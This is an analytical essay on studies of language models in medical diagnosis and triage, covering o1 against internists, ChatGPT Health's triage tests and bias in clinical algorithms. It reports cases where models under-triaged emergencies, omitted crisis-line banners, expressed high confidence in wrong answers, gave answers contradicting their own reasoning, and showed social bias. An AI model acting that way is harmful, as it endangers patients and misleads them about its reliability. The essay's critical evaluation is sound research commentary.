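Both doctors were internists, and neither practised emergency medicine. Panthagani first objects that headlines about AI beating emergency doctors were false, because the researchers had not tested any. Internists are trained to diagnose complicated illnesses, usually with more information than a triage nurse can supply, whereas emergency physicians routinely make judgements from very little. Panthagani notes that the internists did worse than o1 at the two stages emergency doctors normally handle, but caught up at admission, which is internists' usual work.

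This is a reasonable suspicion, but the experiment cannot confirm it. The internists got more information at the same stages as the work became more familiar to them, so either could explain why they caught up. Panthagani's second objection also complicates the first. Emergency doctors deliberately fill their lists with conditions that could kill the patient, even unlikely ones. For chest pain, they would put a heart attack ahead of heartburn, although heartburn often turns out to be the cause. Limited to five diagnoses, they might well score lower than internists on a test that rewards listing the final diagnosis. Nobody knows whether their practice with sparse information would raise their scores more than this caution would lower them.

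The correction to the headlines is valid in either case. Panthagani reports that NPR changed its headline and issued a correction, and that TechCrunch changed its headline and added some of these criticisms to its story. Angelo's article did identify the doctors as internists.

The sample is narrow in other ways too. All the patients came from one Boston teaching hospital within two weeks, and all were ill enough to be admitted to a medical ward or intensive care. The experiment left out people who were sent home or went straight to surgery. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London argued in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that success on cases from Boston reveals little about a 78-year-old with a head injury in a London emergency department. Faisal leads a project to build a European rival to the American models and so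 has an interest in the argument, but also called the study's evaluation methods "exemplary". Brodeur and colleagues accept that performance may vary with the diagnosis, the patient and the place.

### A second opinion or an emergency decision?

The study's press release opened with the claim that AI had "outperformed human doctors in emergency room decisions". Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, told the Science Media Centre that this was too optimistic. The model had given a second opinion on the diagnosis from written records, but it had not made decisions in real time or managed a patient. He thought the paper itself was excellent and careful on this point.

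The authors describe the experiment as a proof of concept, which supports Carneiro. A doctor can judge how urgent a case is, start treatment and decide whether to admit the patient without knowing the final diagnosis. Someone who arrives struggling to breathe needs oxygen and a bed before anyone has decided between pneumonia and heart failure. A list can also score 5 and still be of little use at triage if it doesn't indicate who should be seen first.

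Panthagani suggests measuring how often the model misses a deadly condition, which the Bond score does not measure. Brodeur's team ran a similar test in another experiment, using 18 teaching cases for which physicians had listed the diagnoses a doctor must not miss. Given only the triage information, o1-preview included a median of 92 percent of those diagnoses. That was not significantly better than attending physicians, resident physicians (doctors still in specialist training) or GPT-4, and the team mentions this result among the study's limitations. The test was small and used a different model, but it came closer than the emergency experiment to measuring what triage is for.

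The choice of patients further limits what the experiment can show about triage, because every patient turned out to need a hospital bed. A triage nurse also has to recognise people who can safely wait or go home. As with Microsoft's benchmark, the researchers therefore could not measure false alarms, which take up doctors' time and may lead to scans.

In Narang's interview, Rodman called the result a validation of the models' diagnostic performance, meaning that their success on vignettes was not merely a product of how researchers write and mark them, but added that this does not mean that deploying a model will make a difference to patients. The experiment supports this limited claim reasonably well, because the records were messy and private, the raters mostly could not tell whether a diagnosis came from o1 or a doctor, and o1 still did at least as well as the two doctors.

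Rodman has in mind a "second set of eyes", a program that would run in the background over patients' records and alert the doctor when the diagnosis seemed to be heading the wrong way. For this purpose, the model's average accuracy matters less than its accuracy on the patients the doctor gets wrong. At triage, o1 missed 25 patients and Doctor 1 missed 34. If Doctor 1 missed all the patients o1 missed, o1's list would have been right for nine of the doctor's 34. If Doctor 1 was right about all 25, o1's list would have been right for all 34 patients the doctor missed, but its errors on the other 25 might have led the doctor to abandon some correct diagnoses. The published totals are consistent with any overlap between these extremes.

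### Which patients did the model get wrong?

Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield raised the concern that the model's errors might mainly affect certain groups of patients. In comments to the Science Media Centre, Xing accepted that the gap at triage was real, but objected that the researchers had not analysed "where or for whom the model fails".

The objection is correct, but 76 patients were too few to settle it. Suppose that 19 of them, a quarter, did not speak English, and that o1 was right about 13. Its accuracy for that group would be 68 percent, almost the same as for everyone, but the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 46 to 85 percent, so the model could still be wrong about half of such patients. Comparing several groups reliably would take many hundreds of patients, with enough from each group.

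The researchers could have done a simpler analysis by describing each of the 25 triage failures, including the disease o1 missed, the diseases it suggested instead and whether the mistake would have delayed treatment. This would have distinguished a missed heart attack from a missed urinary infection, which count equally in the 67.1 percent, though it would not have established error rates for any group. Brodeur's team has released its analysis code, but outside researchers cannot do this analysis because patient privacy prevents the team from publishing the emergency records.

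## Does the model reason like a physician?

The Perspective's title says that AI can reason like a physician. A correct diagnosis does not establish this, because a model might recognise a familiar case. A well-written justification is better evidence, but a person or a program can write one after reaching the answer some other way. Physicians also reason by deciding what to ask next and changing their minds when the answer comes back. In the Harvard–Beth Israel study, o1-preview wrote fuller justifications than doctors, but it was only about as good as an older model at estimating how a test result changes the probability of a disease. None of the study's experiments let it gather its own evidence, whereas Microsoft's MAI-DxO does so in simulation.

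Sim and Chen (2025), in *Critique of impure reason*, use "reasoning outcome" for the conclusion and "reasoning behaviour" for the flow of logic that leads to it. They found that most work on medical LLMs measures the outcome and disregards the behaviour. A model's written explanation is an unreliable record of that behaviour. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 current models on questions that most people find easy. In 132 cases a model failed at a simple text procedure, and in 42 of those it worked out the right answer step by step and then gave a different one. Most of the 132 failures came from small, fast models, but the 42 cases show that a model's answer can contradict its explanation.

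### Marks for written reasoning

The study's most direct test of written reasoning used 20 cases from NEJM Healer, a collection of virtual patients for teaching and assessing clinical reasoning. Each case has four parts: the triage presentation, a review of other symptoms, the physical examination and the test results. For each part, o1-preview wrote a summary of the patient's problem, a ranked differential and a justification, producing 80 responses.

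Two attending physicians scored the responses on the R-IDEA scale, which gives up to 10 points for how well a doctor documents their reasoning. The scale covers the case summary, the list of possible diagnoses, the argument for the leading one and the discussion of the alternatives. lifespan.io's *“Thinking” AI Outperforms Human Doctors on Real-Life Data* lists the counts of perfect scores.

| Who wrote the response | Perfect scores | Share |
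|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 78 of 80 | 98% |
| GPT-4 | 47 of 80 | 59% |
| Attending physicians | 28 of 80 | 35% |
| Resident physicians | 16 of 72 | 22% |

The text of the study's early version lists 80 scores for the residents, but its figure shows 312 scores in total, which leaves 72 for the residents.

These gaps are far too large to be due to chance, and the two raters agreed on 79 of the model's 80 responses. But R-IDEA scores are based on written reasoning. A physician who correctly dismisses a diagnosis without recording why loses points, while a language model produces long explanations very easily. Counting only perfect scores also makes the gap look larger than it may be, because a 9 and a 3 both count as failures.

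The raters scored only the model's responses, and the scores for GPT-4 and the doctors came from a 2024 publication. The raters therefore knew whose work they were reading, and they may have been more or less strict than the earlier raters. allenlimd notes that the graders differed, but wrongly adds that the doctors in all these older comparisons had worked on different cases, because the 20 Healer cases were the same.

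The study's six unreleased cases also measure justification, because their rubric gives points for naming the findings that support or oppose each diagnosis. The model's median score was 97 percent, compared with 74 percent for doctors using conventional resources in an earlier study. Brodeur and colleagues estimated the difference at 20 percentage points. With so few cases, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from just below zero to 41 points, and the difference was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.055).

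The two experiments are good evidence that o1-preview explains its diagnoses in writing at least as fully as doctors do, but weaker evidence that it thinks more carefully than they do.

### Diagnoses too dangerous to miss

The Healer cases also show why a high score for written reasoning is not enough. Eighteen of the cases had lists of diagnoses a doctor must not miss. Using the triage information, o1-preview identified a median of 92 percent of these diagnoses, which was not significantly better than doctors or GPT-4.

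In the middle half of its results, the model included 62 to 100 percent of the dangerous diagnoses, so in roughly a quarter of the cases it left out more than a third of them. Yet 78 of its 80 responses received a perfect R-IDEA score, so some must have earned full marks for reasoning while omitting a disease that might kill the patient.

Human physicians did not do significantly better than the model, so the lifespan.io article is generous in calling this result a bright spot for them. The comparison used 16 responses from residents and 18 from each of the other groups, so it could easily have missed a real difference in either direction.

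According to the letter that allenlimd reproduces, the model's lead across the experiments is large where the marking rewards long lists, and small or absent where it rewards focused judgement, as with the cannot-miss diagnoses. This is plausible, but the cannot-miss comparison and the six unreleased cases were also among the study's smallest tests, so a lack of significance there is less informative.

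### Revising a probability

Doctors seldom have proof at the start, so they reason partly by estimating how likely a disease is and adjusting the estimate as results arrive. The pretest probability is the chance of disease before a test is done, and the post-test probability is the chance once the result is known.

Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, give the example of a program that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays with 95 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity. It flags 95 percent of people who have pneumonia and correctly clears 90 percent of those who do not. Suppose that a patient's symptoms suggest a 5 percent chance of pneumonia. Among 2,000 such patients, 100 have the disease and the program flags 95 of them. It also flags 190 of the 1,900 who do not have it. The chance that a flagged patient has pneumonia is therefore

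95 ÷ (95 + 190) = 1/3, or about 33 percent.

After a negative result, the chance falls to 5 in 1,715, or about 0.3 percent. If the pretest probability had been 50 percent, the same positive result would have raised it to about 90 percent. A doctor who looks only at the test's accuracy will badly overestimate the first patient's risk.

Brodeur's team gave o1-preview five primary care cases and asked it for probability estimates before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. They ran each case 100 times and compared the answers with probabilities from a review of the medical literature. The human estimates came from an earlier survey of 553 practitioners (290 residents, 202 attending physicians and 61 nurse practitioners or physician assistants).

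The model performed about as well as GPT-4. It was clearly better in one case, a stress test for coronary artery disease, where its estimates were closer to the reference range than GPT-4's or the practitioners'. According to the letter, all the groups overestimated how likely uncommon conditions were.

This result is disappointing for a model trained to work in steps, because revising a probability is one of the few parts of diagnosis with a correct procedure. The arithmetic probably wasn't the obstacle. The procedure also requires estimates of how common the disease is among similar patients and how accurate the test is. Medical writing describes sick people more often than healthy ones, so a model that learned from it may, like doctors, tend to start with too high a probability. The experiment did not separate these two kinds of error.

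### A study that found weak differentials

The strongest published challenge to the title came out two weeks before the Perspective. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 29 vignettes from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. They revealed each case in stages and asked about the differential, tests to order, final diagnosis and treatment, along with some miscellaneous questions. Each model attempted every vignette three times, which produced 16,254 responses.

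Mass General Brigham, the hospital group whose researchers led the study, says that every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90 percent of the time when given all the relevant information. But failure rates on the differential diagnosis often exceeded 80 percent. Rao's team concluded that models settle on a single answer too early, while clinicians keep several possibilities open.

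The corresponding author, Marc Succi, said in an interview for Medical Economics' *Can AI think like a physician?* (2026) that the early list determines which tests a doctor orders, how quickly the patient gets a diagnosis and what the visit costs. A model might eventually identify a stroke but lose an hour on possibilities that should not have been on the list.

The 80 percent failure rate is compatible with high accuracy on individual options, because many of the questions had several correct options and a response failed unless it included all of them and no incorrect ones. For example, if a question offers ten conditions and a model classifies each one correctly 85 percent of the time, independently of the others, it will get all ten right only about 20 percent of the time and so fail about 80 percent of such questions.

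The study's summary measure, PrIME-LLM, confirms that the models' differentials were better than the failure rate suggests. The researchers plotted a model's accuracy in the five areas on a five-spoked chart, joined the points and divided the area of the shape by the area for a perfect model. If the five accuracies are *a* to *e*, the result is

(*ab* + *bc* + *cd* + *de* + *ea*) ÷ 5.

A model with an accuracy of 0.2 on differentials and perfect accuracy on everything else would score 0.68. The reasoning models averaged 0.76, so the accuracies used to calculate the score must give credit for partly correct lists. Rao's team estimated that question-level accuracy was about 21 percentage points lower for the differential than for the final diagnosis. This is a real weakness, but a much smaller one than the comparison between a success rate above 90 percent and a failure rate above 80 percent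 suggests.

### Why the two studies differ

The choice of models cannot be the whole explanation, because Rao's team also tested o1. A more important difference is how the two studies marked a differential. Brodeur's team used the Bond score, which does not penalise wrong entries in a list, whereas Rao's team penalised both wrong entries and every omission. A long list that included the correct disease could therefore get full marks from Brodeur's team and none from Rao's.

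The settings also differed. Rao and colleagues left optional reasoning modes off to test the basic models, while Brodeur's team, according to the letter, set reasoning effort to high. Even with those modes off, the models designed for reasoning scored 0.76 on PrIME-LLM, compared with 0.67 for the others. Newer models with reasoning fully enabled would probably do better, but this study doesn't show how much of the gap would remain.

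Rao's team tested no doctors and acknowledged in their paper that the study was not designed to compare models with humans. Yet Succi told Medical Economics that the models "still cannot reason with limited information the way a doctor can". The study does not support this, because doctors often disagree about which conditions belong on an early list and might also have failed most of the differential questions under such strict marking. The failure rate also does not show that models settle too early, since a response failed whether it left out a plausible disease or added an implausible one.

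Also, only one medical student scored each response, and the vignettes are public, so the models may have seen them in training. That would have raised the models' scores, which makes the poor differentials more notable. Rao's comparison between stages is the most reliable part of the study, because the same markers applied the same rules throughout. The models did worse early in a case than at the end, and Brodeur's team found the same with o1 in the emergency department. The two doctors in Brodeur's study also improved as the records grew, so this pattern does not by itself distinguish a model's reasoning from a physician's.

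### Signs of how a model reaches its answer

Arya Rao told Science News, in remarks repeated by Smithsonian magazine, that what developers call reasoning is not how medical schools teach students to reason. Toma and Yusupov go further, describing LLMs as pattern-matching engines that approximate a differential diagnosis without understanding the disease. Experienced doctors also recognise patterns, so the way a model was trained is not enough to show whether it reasons like a physician. A more informative test is to change a detail of a case that should or should not affect the answer and see whether the model's answer changes.

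A review, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, describes a study by Hager and colleagues in which LLMs' performance on 2,400 real patient cases depended on how much information they received and in what order. Both findings count against the models. Reading the same findings in a different order should not change the diagnosis. Hager's team tested models older than o1, so the problem may be smaller now.

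Kelly and colleagues analysed wrong answers from current models. In 8 percent of them, the model had solved the familiar version of a puzzle, or accepted a false premise, instead of attending to a changed detail. A similar mistake in medicine would be to diagnose the textbook disease when one unusual finding rules it out. The 8 percent is a share of errors, though, and the best models answered at least 96 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. Nobody has reported a comparable test in which doctors and current models work through altered versions of the same patient cases.

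### What a written record leaves out

Even the plain findings in a medical record reflect a clinician's reasoning. If a note mentions crackling sounds at the base of the left lung, someone decided to listen there, recognised the sound and thought it worth recording. A doctor who suspects heart failure will also check the neck veins and ankles, and will record the results even if they are normal. The text therefore contains clues to the doctor's thinking as well as facts about the patient, but nothing that the doctor overlooked.

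Brodeur and colleagues stressed this limit themselves. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that they said clinicians also pay attention to images, sounds and nonverbal cues. Rodman told Narang that he looks at his patients and can "hear the hesitation in their voices". If a patient hesitates before answering a question about alcohol, the doctor learns something that may never reach the chart.

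Comparing doctors and the model on text alone excludes much of what doctors are good at, so treating the result as a comparison of diagnostic ability can be called a false equivalency. But the doctors and the model had the same text, which makes the comparison a fair test of who interprets a record better. That is the right test for a program that will review records and offer a second opinion, but not for one meant to see patients, because a doctor seeing patients can also look, listen and touch. Testing such a program would require comparing a doctor in the room with a model working from whatever it could perceive for itself.

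### Images and sound

Models can now take in medical images, which supply some of what the text leaves out, but their results are mixed. *Comparative analysis of multimodal large language models GPT-4o and o1 versus clinicians* found that o1 was more than 90 percent accurate in every specialty on published case challenges, some of which included scans or pathology slides. In Rao's study, seven of the 18 models that accept images did significantly better on questions with an image than on those without, and the rest showed no significant difference. The two sets contained different questions, so those with images may have been easier, or their text may have given away the answer. Rao and colleagues describe the gains as limited and inconsistent.

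Other tests have exposed serious errors. *Comparative Expert Evaluation of Multimodal Large Language Models for Pediatric Rash Diagnosis* reports that, with one attempt at each of 15 children's cases, ChatGPT chose the correct diagnosis in 60 percent, Gemini in 80 percent and Grok in 87 percent. Toma and Yusupov describe an experiment by Hong and colleagues in which five models read a head CT scan. One model mistook a stroke caused by a blockage for a bleed and put it on the wrong side of the brain. Doctors treat some blockages with clot-dissolving drugs but withhold them when they see a bleed, so this error could deny a patient urgent treatment. The experiment used only one case, so it can't show how often such errors occur.

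Results from outside medicine suggest that models are generally weak at interpreting images. Kelly and colleagues traced 73 percent of wrong answers to visual perception, most often to misjudging a position or direction or to miscounting objects. Questions with images made up 58 percent of the test, so they would have produced most of the errors even if models handled images as well as text. The difference is clearer when the models have to be consistent. On sets of four similar questions, each attempted repeatedly, the nine best models got every attempt right for 83 to 97 percent of the text-only sets but only 64 to 89 percent of the sets with images.

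More reasoning did little to help on vision tasks. Reducing the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low lowered its consistency score by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only three on vision. The training that made o1 good at written cases may therefore help much less when a model has to examine a rash. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive judgements about pictures, similarly attributes 53 percent of 24 models' failures to perception and only 5 percent to abstract reasoning. The most common error was missing the decisive visual cue, which is also a familiar way for doctors to miss a diagnosis.

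Sound has received less attention in these studies. In *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making*, Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier (2026) gave a model control of four simulated emergencies, which required it to interpret text, audio and scans in real time. They compared it with an expert emergency physician and more than 14,000 attempts by medical students, and judged it a competent virtual physician that could stabilise the patients. This task is closer to a physician's reasoning than any of the written tests, because the model had to act and then respond to what happened. But a simulated patient can show only the signs its designers included, so the simulation cannot test whether a model would notice a sign they had not thought of.

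## Why is diagnostic accuracy not enough?

Hopkins and Cornelisse use two examples to support their claim that an accurate system can still be unsafe or unfair. ChatGPT Health gave a kind of advice that its maker said it was not intended for. An older algorithm that disadvantaged Black patients worked as designed, but its developer had chosen the wrong thing to predict.

### ChatGPT Health and triage

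OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026 as a separate space within ChatGPT where users could connect their medical records and fitness apps. In *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), the company described it as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", but also wrote that more than 260 physicians had helped shape the answers, including "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician". Advising people how soon to see a doctor is very close to triage, so the Perspective's description of the product as not designed for triage fits OpenAI's disclaimer better than it fits the rest of the announcement.

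Two days after ChatGPT Health launched, a team at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), the team wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine. Each had one version with only symptoms and history, and another that added findings such as vital signs or laboratory results. The team then varied each of these 60 versions in 16 ways, which produced 960 responses. They changed the patient's race and sex, mentioned obstacles such as poor insurance, or added a friend's opinion that it was nothing serious.

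Three physicians on the team had independently set the correct level of urgency for each vignette, using guidelines from 58 professional societies, and agreed very closely (kappa 0.90). For half of the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The main results come from the other 30, which had one correct level.

| Correct advice | Vignettes | Responses | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
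| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

The tool did worst on the least and most urgent cases. When people could have stayed at home, it told most of them to see a doctor, though it sent none to an emergency department. That error is rarely dangerous, but it wastes appointments, which is part of what the Perspective means by cost-effectiveness. In the emergencies, 33 of the 64 responses (51.6 percent) advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

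### What "more than half of emergencies" means

The 64 emergency responses describe only two patients, one having an asthma attack and the other with diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. The asthma patient accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The other five came from the version of the ketoacidosis case that included laboratory results.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested ChatGPT Health on four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. It under-triaged none of them in 128 responses. Pooling all six conditions would lower the under-triage rate from 52 percent to 17 percent. Neither figure is an estimate of how often the tool fails in real emergencies, because that depends on which emergencies people describe to it. But the experiment shows that the tool could miss a patient who is getting worse but does not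 yet seem to be in crisis.

The tool's explanations for the asthma patient show how this happened. People having an asthma attack usually breathe fast, which lowers the carbon dioxide in their blood, so a slightly raised level suggests that they are tiring. ChatGPT Health described the raised level as "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but then gave reasons to discount it, including that the patient was "still speaking in full sentences". In the ketoacidosis case, it named the condition correctly, called it early or mild, and sometimes recommended care outside hospital. Both answers would have earned full marks for diagnosis in the Harvard–Beth Israel study. They are the evaluation's best evidence for the Perspective's argument because the advice could have harmed the patient even though the diagnosis was right.

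Friends' opinions had a smaller effect than some summaries suggest. In the vignettes with two acceptable levels, adding a friend's opinion raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3 to 13.3 percent. Of the 32 recommendations that changed after an opinion, 30 were within the range the physicians accepted.

More worryingly, ChatGPT Health showed its banner linking to a US crisis line in only four of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. For one patient, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms and history, but in none when the researchers added normal laboratory results, which do not show that a suicidal person is safe. A score for diagnosis or triage would not count the missing banner as an error.

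### OpenAI's reply and later tests

An OpenAI spokesperson told Medical Economics that the study did not reflect normal use, because ChatGPT Health was built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. The spokesperson added that few people had access and that OpenAI was still improving the product's safety before a wider release. The roughly 40 million daily users that Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* attributes to the tool probably include everyone who asked ChatGPT about health, since ChatGPT Health still had a waiting list.

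The objection about conversations has some support. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.3 Instant and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same 60 vignettes without the 16 variations. They could not test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in Australia. They varied whether the message kept its original wording or sounded more like a patient, and whether the model had to choose a lettered level or could answer freely. The table gives the under-triage rates for the four emergency vignettes.

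| Wording of the message | Answer as a letter | Answer in prose |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17% | 35% |
| Patient's style | 21% | 50% |

All the prose answers to patient-style messages that counted as under-triage were placed in the "24–48 hours" category. Most of them told the patient to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading was high. The original scale had no level for same-day care, so the two language models that scored the answers put this advice in the nearest lower category. Across all 60 vignettes, 60 percent of the prose answers to these messages gave advice that depended on something the patient still had to check or report.

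The 52 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to what a typical user would experience. But the retest does not show that ChatGPT Health is safe. The models under-triaged the symptoms-only asthma case in most attempts, whatever the format. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also withdrew an earlier claim that natural conversation improves the models' performance, after the larger experiment suggested the opposite. And conditional advice is safe only if the patient can follow it, which someone short of breath and alone at night may not be able to do.

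Part of the disagreement is about medicine. Ramaswamy's team wrote that no experienced clinician would delay care in the cases the tool under-triaged, but a physician who audited the retest thought same-day care was acceptable for the symptoms-only asthma patient. Neither team tested nurses and doctors on the same messages, which would have shown how much clinicians vary. The Perspective's most striking example therefore lacks the human comparison that the paper recommends.

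OpenAI has since reported large improvements. When it opened the feature to US users in July 2026, one of its vice-presidents said that its latest models correctly recommend immediate emergency care more than 99 percent of the time, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. That figure comes from OpenAI's own evaluations. A separate comparison on breathing problems, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, found weaker results. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in four of 50 high-risk responses (8 percent), Gemini 3.5 Flash in eight and Grok 4.1 in eleven. The results are not directly comparable, because a high-risk question does not always call for an ambulance. Both suggest that current models do much better than the 52 percent figure implies, but it remains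 unclear whether serious errors are now rare or merely less common.

Users cannot rely on a chatbot's stated confidence to identify the remaining errors. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked the chatbots to rate their confidence in each answer. They gave a high rating to 95.6 percent of their answers, including all 23 that under-triaged an emergency.

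### Validation does not limit use

The Mount Sinai experiment only partly supports the Perspective's warning that systems go beyond the task they were validated for. ChatGPT Health answered all 960 requests, but the prompt had instructed it to choose one of four levels of urgency. The experiment therefore shows that the tool would triage on request, but not whether it would do so unprompted.

OpenAI's own usage data are stronger evidence. *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that people with access to the dedicated health space held more than 70 percent of their health conversations outside it. OpenAI responded by letting ChatGPT use connected health information in any conversation, with the user's permission.

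A person who asks what a potassium result means may next ask whether to go to hospital. If the developer has tested only the tool's explanations of results, its answer to the second question is untested, even though it appears in the same conversation and sounds just as confident. Programming the tool to refuse such questions would keep it to its tested uses, but could leave someone without advice when they are in danger. It would be better for developers to test the uses they can foresee, including those their disclaimers exclude.

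Disclaimers also complicate accountability. Fierce Healthcare reports that a Florida man has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's advice delayed his treatment for a blood clot in the lungs in 2025. He wants the court to halt ChatGPT Health, which launched after the alleged events, until independent evaluators find it safe. OpenAI maintains that ChatGPT is not meant for diagnosis or treatment. The claim is unproven, but it illustrates the question of responsibility that the Perspective raises, because no clinician reviewed the chatbot's advice before the patient made his decision.

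### An algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

The second example is older and did not involve an LLM. American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as a nurse who coordinates their care. Places are limited, so many health systems used a commercial algorithm to find the patients who needed them most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The bias arose in five steps:

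1. The developer needed something measurable to stand for a patient's future need for care, and chose future health-care costs.
2. The algorithm learned to predict those costs from insurance records. It did not use race.
3. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because they had less access to care.
4. The algorithm therefore predicted lower costs for Black patients and gave them lower scores.
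5. Health systems offered help to the people with the highest scores, so a Black patient had to be sicker than a white patient to get it.

Suppose two patients have equally severe diabetes and kidney disease. One sees specialists regularly and receives care costing $12,000 a year. The other cannot get time off work for appointments and receives care costing $8,000. If the programme assigns a coordinating nurse to everyone with a predicted cost above $10,000, it admits the first patient and rejects the second, who arguably needs the nurse more.

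Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Cornelisse told The Medical Republic that the algorithm's under-allocation of care affected millions of patients. In the study, "millions" refers to everyone the algorithm affected, not just those who wrongly missed out on help.

This case supports the Perspective's argument better than ChatGPT Health does, because the algorithm was good at its task. It predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed a problem. Removing race from the data would not have helped either, since the algorithm did not use it. Obermeyer's team found the problem by comparing the scores with how ill the patients were. They then worked with the developer on a version that predicted both health and cost,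 which greatly reduced the bias.

### Bias in language models

An LLM has no single target, such as cost, that a developer could replace, and it can absorb prejudices in its training text. Researchers usually test for bias by changing one detail about a patient while keeping the medical facts the same, then checking whether the advice changes.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a 2025 study in which Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine LLMs 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different social descriptions of the patient. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as for other patients. They also recommended advanced scans more often for patients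 with high incomes.

Most of these differences led to more care, whereas the cost algorithm gave Black patients less. But more care can also harm patients, since an unnecessary invasive procedure carries risks and a psychiatric assessment may delay the search for a physical illness. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise on the newer GPT-5 with 500 emergency vignettes, and found no improvement over GPT-4o and worse results on several measures.

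A 2026 study by Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center has the advantage of using real outcomes. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes how the researchers used records from Stanford and Beth Israel to pair emergency patients who had looked equally sick on arrival, though only one in each pair later got worse. Given neutral clinical information, the models were well above chance at picking the patient who would get worse. The researchers then added one detail to that patient's summary and checked whether the models changed their choice.

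Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department was harmful in every model and dataset, and reversed the choice in up to 9.4 percent of comparisons. Mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies reversed it in up to 9.5 percent. Stigmatising phrases were more harmful than neutral wording of the same idea, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Race, language and insurance status had no consistent harmful effect.

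The result for race does not contradict the 2025 findings, because Omar's team counted any change in the recommendation, while Jarrett's counted only changes that moved priority away from the patient who got worse. Bias can also enter through details that are associated with a patient's background. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) tested 32 such details and reported discriminatory triage decisions. A hospital that checked only whether a model treats Black and white patients alike could therefore miss a bias against people with a psychiatric history.

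The ChatGPT Health experiment was too small to show whether the tool under-triages Black patients more often than white patients. Across the vignettes with a single correct answer, it under-triaged 17.0 percent of Black patients and 14.3 percent of white patients. The confidence interval for the difference ran from about 8 points lower for Black patients to 14 points higher. In the ketoacidosis case with laboratory results, the tool under-triaged four of eight Black patients and one of eight white patients, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 28 percent of the time if race had no effect.

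### When clinicians follow a biased model

A doctor who checks the AI's answer might catch these errors, but the answer can also change the doctor's mind. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), a randomised study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants read vignettes about people with acute breathing failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. For some vignettes, they also saw an AI model's prediction based on the chest X-ray.

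On their own, the clinicians were right 73 percent of the time. A standard model raised their accuracy by about three percentage points. The researchers also built deliberately biased models, including one that overdiagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or older. Seeing these models' predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by about 11 points.

Some clinicians also saw an image marking the parts of the X-ray on which the model had supposedly relied. When the model was biased, the marked parts were often irrelevant to the disease, which should have been a warning. Clinicians who saw the images regained only about two of the 11 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is a serious problem for proposals that depend on transparency, because explanations protect patients only if busy clinicians can recognise bad ones.

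The biases were stronger than a hospital would knowingly accept, and the clinicians answered a survey instead of treating patients. The models also classified images rather than writing text. An LLM's argument might be easier to check than a highlighted X-ray, or it might just be more persuasive. This uncertainty is one reason for trials of doctors working with LLMs.

### The rest of clinical work

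Even a fair and accurate diagnostic tool would help with only a small part of a clinician's job. In 2025, Suhana Bedi and colleagues at Stanford University introduced a benchmark called MedHELM. They worked with 29 clinicians to list 121 tasks that an LLM might do in medicine, and grouped them into five areas.

| Area | Examples |
|---|---|
| Clinical decision support | Diagnosing, planning treatment, predicting risks |
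| Clinical note generation | Recording visits, procedures and care plans |
| Patient communication and education | Explaining a condition, answering patients' messages |
| Medical research assistance | Searching the literature, finding patients for trials |
| Administration and workflow | Scheduling, billing, coordinating care |

The six experiments in the Harvard–Beth Israel study all belong in the first area. They did not test whether a model can explain a diagnosis to a frightened patient, write an accurate discharge note or arrange a follow-up appointment. These tasks also affect safety, because a correct diagnosis does little good if the patient misunderstands the instructions or the referral never arrives.

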